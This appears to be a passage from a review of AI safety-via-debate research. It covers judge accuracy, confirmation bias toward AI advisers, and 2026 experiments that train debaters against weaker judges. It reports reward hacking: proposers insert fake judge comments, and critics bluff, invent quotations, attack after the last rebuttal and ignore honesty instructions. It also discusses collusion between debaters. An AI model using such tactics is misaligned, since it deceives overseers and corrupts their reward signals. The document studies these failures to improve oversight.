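The data are too few to support that, and they are compatible with both complete transfer and none. The interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −15 to 13 points. If nothing had transferred, people would have scored about 50%, only 7 or 8 points below the main condition, and a difference of that size is well inside the interval. The p-value of 1.0 does not show that transfer failed, because it comes from a severe correction for multiple tests. Without the correction it would be about 0.14.

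### How model judges compared

The team gave the same debates to eight language models. They first asked each model for its own answer. In a second version, they told the model to hold a true or false general belief, so that about half of its initial answers would be wrong, as people's were.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before → after | Assigned belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
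| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

An asterisk marks a change that was significant after correction. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Consultancy lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

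The figures support a narrower contrast than the paper's title, which says that people correct themselves through debate and weaker models do not. Without an assigned belief, the five larger models were right at least 85% of the time before the debate, so they had at most 15 points to gain and far more to lose. GPT-5.2 gained fewer points than people did, but it eliminated 37% of its errors, compared with 28% for people in the main debate condition. All five models were more accurate than the human judges both before and after the debate.

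When models started near 50%, as people did, two of the five larger ones gained 7 to 10 points, close to the 10-point gain for the combined human groups. The other three barely moved, but this may not reflect how well they judge arguments. The prompt told them to respond from the assigned point of view, not to use their general knowledge, and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief might have been following the instruction to respond from that point of view, a problem Carro and colleagues acknowledged. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after a debate when its assigned belief was true and slightly less accurate when it was false, so the two effects cancelled out.

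The three small models failed because they tended to favor whichever argument came first. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second, compared with 68% and 27% for Gemma. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The team presented every debate in both orders, which balances out the bias in the average results but doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

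Carro and colleagues suggested that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Their model judges probably knew most of these facts from training, while their human judges did not. This fits the earlier results with hidden passages, where model judges gained a lot from debate. If this explanation is right, the human and model judges in this study differed because of how much they knew about the subject, and the difference could reverse on a subject that people know better than models do.

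### Panels of judges

Theoretical work had suggested that a varied jury might resist judge hacking better than a single judge. To test panels of people, the team sorted 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, and took each group's majority verdict. They also tried weighting each vote by the judge's confidence.

| Decision by three people | Before debate | After debate |
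|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were significant (p = 0.028). Carro and colleagues reported weighted voting as their most accurate method for human judges, though its lead over a simple majority was two groups out of 72. The voters' individual answers are also already included in the results above, so the panels do not independently confirm that debate works.

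If each of three judges is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

The 324 individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. With p = 0.586, the formula gives 63% for a panel of three, which is about 4 points higher and almost exactly what the team found. When p is below one half, the formula gives less than p, so a panel is less accurate than a single judge. This would happen with the erroneous judges, whose accuracy remained below 50% after every kind of debate.

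Weighting verdicts by confidence makes sense only if confident people are right more often, and after debates they were. Across the main condition and the human discussion groups, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75.

Discussion did not improve accuracy beyond what voting achieved. In groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes, accuracy fell from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who exchanged arguments with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

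Panels of models gained little. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs reached 53.8% accuracy by majority vote and 55.3% by weighted vote, and seven copies were not significantly better. The team had assigned most members of each panel either the true belief or the false one, and the verdict usually matched the majority's belief. After the debate, panels with a true majority were right 95% of the time, while those with a false majority were right 12% of the time. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that had the right answer abandoned it or could not agree.

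The exception was a panel of seven judges drawn from five different models, with varied personas. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the team changed the models and personas together, it is unclear which mattered. The team also suggested that wrong views may be more persuasive than right ones among identical judges. In panels of three, 26% of outnumbered judges with a true belief gave up the right answer during discussion, while 18% of those with a false belief switched to the right answer. After correction, that difference had a p-value of 0.55, so it is only a reason to run a larger test.

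### Judges who trust the system they are checking

A judge can also be biased about the adviser. Someone who knows that an AI system is usually right has a reason to accept its answer before checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) using open consultancy, where the model gives its own best answer.

They first re-examined data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman, Hyun and others, which had suggested that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, however, wrong answers followed longer conversations (5.6 messages on average) than right answers did (4.5), and people did best when they had not consulted the model at all. On questions about long stories,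 conversation length made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues proposed that many people had given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 65%, while the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, they score 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%, which is better than either alone, even though nobody has evaluated an argument. Such a person catches the model's mistakes only on questions they could already answer, so the method fails on the questions that scalable oversight is meant for. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people behaved this way. They may have talked longer because a question was hard, and people get more hard questions wrong whatever their strategy.

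In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model argued for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model. If the verdicts are independent, the confidence interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the debates may have helped a little. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

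The main experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each received 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The steps for each question were as follows:

1. The participant stated how likely each of two answers was.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".
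3. Half of the participants also read suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check that answer.
4. The participant gave new probabilities, searched online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave final ones.

Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. The interval for the difference is only about 2 points either way, so the suggestions had no useful effect on accuracy for these questions. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so twenty minutes of research per question again did no better than accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

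On average, research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. One participant reasoned that the AI must be correct because nothing had specifically contradicted it.

Some of this is reasonable. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and a search exposes 40% of its wrong answers, someone who searches and finds no error should become 83% confident in the answer. But their confidence should drop to zero when the search exposes an error, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall, from 75% to 50% in this example. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they were misreading what they found or giving too much weight to whatever agreed with GPT-4.

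Recchia and colleagues called this confirmation bias. The experiment cannot fully separate it from the difficulty of the questions, since no group researched them without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Only 12 of GPT-4's answers were wrong, and an online search might mislead anyone on some of those questions. When experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for those 12 questions, they thought only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer. Participants did raise their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so their research helped somewhat.

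These experiments did not include a debate with rebuttals, and Recchia and colleagues said their results imply little about stronger methods. The results do imply that debate experiments have made the judge's task artificially easy, because judges usually have not known which answer the AI system would give if asked directly. A real supervisor often knows or can guess that answer, and may side with it before the debate begins. The researchers recommended showing judges the system's own answer first, and checking whether any method beats simply accepting it. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which a method had beaten open consultancy.

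The study of little-known technologies would probably fail that check. Carro and colleagues did not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 chose the right statement when asked directly, but the five larger models they used as weaker judges were right 85% to 93% of the time without help. A person who simply asked Opus would almost certainly have beaten the 58.6% accuracy that people reached after reading its debates. But accepting a model's answer offers no protection if the model deceives without instruction, and Opus argued for the false statement in these debates only because the team told it to.

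## Training models on the outcome of debates

Before 2026, almost every debate experiment measured only whether debate helped a judge. Radhakrishnan trained debaters, as did Arnesen and colleagues, but both studies assigned the debaters answers to defend. In 2026, several groups tested whether training through debate improves a model's own answers. They had the model write an answer and a critic attack it, then used the judge's verdict as the reward.

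### What counts as success

After training, the developer needs only the proposer's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues discard the critic and any later speeches. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's answers improve. The judge must also keep favouring correct answers throughout training, because the models are learning what persuades it.

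A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its rewards are useful for training. Suppose 80% of a model's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is right only 42% of the time, but correct solutions earn an average reward of 0.3 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still pushes the model towards correct solutions. A judge that accepts 95% of solutions, whether or not they are correct, is right 77% of the time, but its rewards don't favour correct solutions.

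In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the example, the judge with 42% accuracy scores 0.18 and the one with 77% accuracy scores 0. If the coefficient falls during training, the models are learning to hack the judge.

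These experiments need to compare debate training with two alternatives. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge rewards the proposer after reading its solution, with no critic. In the second, a program rewards answers that match the known solution, which gives an approximate upper limit on how well debate training could do. All the tasks have known answers so that researchers can measure progress, but debate training does not use those answers.

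### Best-of-N in place of training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, first imitated them with best-of-N sampling. Earlier experiments had used it to pick persuasive arguments for an assigned answer. Here it picks the answer as well:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. For longer debates, it also writes 20 rebuttals of each critique.
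2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each exchange and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get against a critic who draws m critiques and keeps the most damaging one.
4. They then calculate which solution a proposer would choose if it drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest score from step 3.
5. They check how often the chosen solution is correct.

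If the N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the one with rank k is chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers can therefore vary how strongly each side is optimized without generating any new text. Even so, a debate with rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per problem.

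The main results cover 28 problems of three kinds: competitive programming from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. The researchers chose problems that Sonnet solved in at most 60% of attempts. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy (judge hacking). On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

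Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming and Lean. On programming and the puzzles, debate also did better than an equivalent amount of extra thinking by the proposer, so the benefit there did not come only from more text. On Lean, extra thinking worked better. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean.

Selecting the most damaging critiques had no detectable effect on accuracy compared with using a random critique, though the sample was too small to exclude a modest benefit. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection helped because it favoured critiques that found an input on which the program failed. On at least one problem, no critic could find such an input, and selection reduced accuracy. In a follow-up analysis in the comments, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over them, and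 little came from choosing the harshest.

One published example shows that a critique can convince the judge that a program is wrong using a faulty proof. The program used a made-up formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point on a branching path. In the simplest case that exposes the error, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. The formula gives 6 steps. A weak critique also put the answer at 6, in agreement with the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique put the answer at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and then an average of four to reach the other. The critic was right that the program fails, but the judge did not notice the error in its proof.

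Sonnet also had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust the critics. A more basic limitation is that best-of-N chooses among solutions to one problem at a time, so it cannot show whether a model in training would learn a trick that fools the judge on every problem.

### Critics that won with false attacks

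A separate team trained debaters by reinforcement learning on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the shorter debates, the critic replied once to the proposed solution. The longer debates added a response from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. The team reported one run for each debate length, one for consultancy and one with known answers.

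With the weak judge, accuracy rose in all four runs, and both debate runs ended with accuracy between that of the consultancy run and that of the run trained on known answers. When the team used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the runs were too close to rank. This judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

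The critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language rather than to argue more honestly. In the longer debates, it would first say that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps in these debates, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

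The proposer kept improving anyway. Even when the judge rejects most solutions, a correct one can still be more likely to be accepted than an incorrect one, as in the example of the judge with 42% accuracy. The team thought the judge hacking might be acceptable if only the proposer's answers matter, but still regarded it as perhaps its most important finding. It blamed the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, faces no penalty for lying and speaks last. Possible remedies include penalizing the critic when the proposer exposes a false objection, and having both sides write their closing statements simultaneously.

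The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for debate. Each condition had only one run, so differences between runs may be due to chance. The team also acknowledged that it had worked harder on the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and had not run enough comparisons to tell which part of the debate helped.

### A critic that protected the judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in which debate kept the judge useful for longer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

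The same model played both roles, with different prompts:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. If a share r of the verdicts favours the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. With six favourable verdicts out of eight, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.
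5. Training updates the model for both roles. The judge never changes.

Critics who exceeded the word limit lost part of their reward.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

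| Training method | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With the unrounded figures, the share of the gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This share is much less certain than a single figure makes it look. The published intervals imply that debate led by about 0.7 to 3.5 points and recovered about 17% to 74% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes even these ranges too narrow. They pooled four runs with a critic and three without, and had only one run with known answers.

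The stability after the peak matters more in practice than the two extra points. Kenton and colleagues could find the best moment to stop only because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to do open-ended research would see the reward rising without knowing that the work was getting worse. However, debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training data taught the model to solve problems and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

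### What the models learned

The proposers trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into their solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposers also adopted an authoritative tone or declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

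Best-of-N on separate problems cannot detect a universal trick like this. In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. The results suggested that skill at persuading the judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics does, plausibly because the same flattering remark works on any solution, while each problem may need different mathematics.

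Proposers that faced a critic did not develop the same habits, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critics often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified. They also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts. Critics often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did so later. The usual prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning soon led critics to ignore this instruction. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

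Kenton and colleagues also tried several alternatives to a trained critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered accuracy. In preliminary experiments, using a critic that did not learn during training was no better than using none. The researchers concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the proposer.

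In Arcadia's results, by contrast, an ordinary prompted critic gave nearly all of the benefit. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-N puts less pressure on the judge than a full training run. Arcadia's team suggested that a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to get past a fixed one. Neither test was large enough to show this.

### Limits on the critic

Debate worked in the DeepMind experiment only after the team restricted the critic. In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer. Because the judge tended to believe longer text, the critic won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players.

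Limits of up to 150 words prevented this collapse. But Kenton and colleagues found that critics still used bold type and capital letters, and claimed that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. A short limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. The prime-counting example in Irving and colleagues' proposal needs only one small check at the end, but a flaw in a long proof may take more than 150 words to describe to someone who has not seen it.

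The judge may have been the main obstacle to better critiques. In a separate experiment, the team froze the proposer and trained critics on known answers. A critic rewarded for correctly assessing solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could evidently recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

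The judge's task also removed some of the advantage debate is supposed to have. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution that contains a mistake can still end in the right answer, so finding a mistake did not show that the answer was wrong. The judge might have had to solve the problem itself, which is harder than checking the disputed step.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

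Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate matters more when the judge is less capable. They took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which left the judge barely able to solve a problem by itself. They then compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

The weakened judge was hacked fastest with no critic and resisted hacking best with the rebuttal. The trained models were also least accurate with no critic and most accurate with the rebuttal. The weakened judge with the rebuttal produced a model nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge produced with a single critique. The rebuttal had given the normal judge no advantage, as a single critique had already protected its performance. Earlier experiments with prompted models had found little or no benefit from further rounds,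 so this is some of the best evidence that a reply can help, at least when the judge cannot check the work alone.

The critics in these debates mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When they were right, it was usually about a copying mistake. In their rebuttals, proposers used bold type, capital letters and accusatory language against the critic. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone.

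One of the team's prompts also told the proposer to mislead by giving a wrong final answer. Early in training, a proposer sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Reinforcement learning soon overrode the instruction, and these proposers reached a peak accuracy similar to that of proposers with ordinary prompts. Apparently, they could earn reward more easily by solving the problem than by defending a false answer.

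Critics told to lead the judge to the wrong verdict were harder to correct. With the weakened judge, they kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, although the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as usual. Prompting a model to mislead is a mild test of misalignment because nothing in its earlier training had given it a reason to do so. Kenton and colleagues left tests of learned deception to later work.

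### Why the two training experiments seem to disagree

Both teams trained a proposer and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their results were fairly similar, although one reported that debate reduced judge hacking and the other that critics learned to hack the judge. Both found that debate produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic, and both saw critics win by bluster when the rules allowed it.

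| | MATH experiment | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems at the start | Largely within the debaters' ability | About a third unsolved |
| Measure of judge hacking | Agreement with the truth | Matthews coefficient |
| Runs with a critic | One per format | Four in the main comparison |

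According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the other team limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. This could explain the critics' behaviour. When most solutions are correct, a critic seldom has a real error to report, so it can raise its reward much further by discrediting correct work. In the DeepMind experiment, about a third of the early solutions were wrong, and critics gained more reward by learning to find errors.

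The judge's strength probably mattered too. DeepMind's critic models also relied mainly on bluffing when the judge was weakened, and in the MATH experiment the stronger judge resisted false attacks for longer. The word limit may also have mattered, since DeepMind's training failed without it.

The two reports also measured the judge differently. The MATH team measured the judge's accuracy, which falls when the judge becomes stricter with every solution, even if it still rates correct ones higher. The other report used the Matthews coefficient, which is less sensitive to this. The difference in measures may explain some of the contrast between their results. Nobody has yet varied the problems, the judge and the word limit one at a time, so it is not known how much each contributed.

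### Image games with a trained judge

Another 2026 experiment used the 2018 image game to study why an opponent helps. An agent names the class of an image, such as a digit or an item of clothing, and a weak judge sees only 4 of the image's 36 squares. The agent picks all four in consultancy, while an adversary picks two of them in debate. A search procedure found the agents' best moves against the judge, so they didn't need training. The main measure was how often the agent named the right class, which corresponds to the accuracy of a trained proposer.

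The researchers first used a fixed judge that had learned from randomly chosen squares. As they let the consultant search harder for squares that would convince this judge, the judge's accuracy fell by between 3 and 23 points across all six sets of images. With debate, accuracy stayed roughly level, and at full search strength it was 5 to 23 points higher than with the consultant. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with language models, where results deteriorated without a critic but not with debate.

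But debate was never more than 3 points better than a consultant that picked squares at random instead of searching. The adversary mostly prevented damage. It did not help the judge settle questions that the judge could not otherwise have settled, which is the benefit expected from the complexity theory argument.

The researchers then trained the judge on the games it would have to decide. On the handwritten digits, the judge's accuracy was 61% with random squares and 96% with a consultant. It was 92% when an adversary chose two of the four squares and only had to cast doubt on the agent's answer. Across the experiment, debate was about as effective as consultancy. A judge that has learned how an adviser selects evidence can apparently correct for that selection without an opponent's help.

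This experiment used tiny image classifiers, and its judges were trained on the correct labels, which a supervisor would not have for the tasks where debate is needed. The evidence also consisted of real squares of the image, so it could not be false. The result still suggests a simpler explanation for DeepMind's success, which is that an opponent may help by making a fixed judge's weaknesses harder for the proposer to exploit. To show that debate extends what a judge can supervise, an experiment would need debate to outperform consultancy with a judge trained for consultancy.

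### A test of prover-estimator debate

None of these experiments dealt directly with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to prevent them. It works as follows:

1. The prover states an answer and splits the case for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
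3. The prover picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and splits that claim in turn.
4. This continues until a claim is simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest side claimed that none of 1,024 intervals contained a factor, and the honest side had to guess which claim was false. An estimator that knows exactly one claim is false can instead give each claim a 1,023 in 1,024 probability of being true. Whichever true claim the prover picks, the estimate is almost right, so the prover gains very little. The estimates together still imply that the number is not prime.

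The protection can also work against a sound argument, because slight doubts about many steps can add up. The theory therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the verdict on the claim above them. It also requires that the prover know how to answer the claims correctly, which Irving calls A-provability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play this game using long stories from QuALITY. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B, and larger models acted as the trusted judge at the end. They trained the estimator to minimise the Brier score of its probabilities, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

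Guan and Hou reported that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou concluded that a game can reward honesty at its equilibrium while gradient-based training, which changes a model in many small steps, never reaches that equilibrium. They also argued that the small scale of their experiment does not fully explain the failure.

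The general point is sound, and the judge hacking in the other training experiments supports it, but the test provides little evidence about this protocol. The theory assumes that players are close to their best possible strategies, while a model with one billion parameters struggles to read a 5,000-token story at all. In the runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The schedule allowed at most 20 updates to the prover. QuALITY is also an odd choice for testing a defence against obfuscation, because obfuscation had caused few problems in Michael and colleagues' debates about such stories. Irving considers the experiments since the original debate work too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes to build datasets that test for them.

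### Stronger systems

Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of AI models to judge the training of the next. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results without reading most of the outputs. The gap in ability between judge and model would stay moderate, as it was in their experiment, where the two had similar designs and training. A person supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

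The two debaters might also cooperate. Debate gives a useful reward only if both sides are trying to win, and in these experiments one model played both sides. Kenton and colleagues argue that training should start before a model is misaligned enough to collude, and that the rewards should then discourage it from learning to collude. They do not claim that debate would make an already hostile system safe.

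Researchers differ widely over how hard it will be to align superhuman systems. At a public debate in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected the task to be more or less beyond current human institutions. Irving, by then chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. The mathematics experiments cannot settle this question, since DeepMind's judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help.
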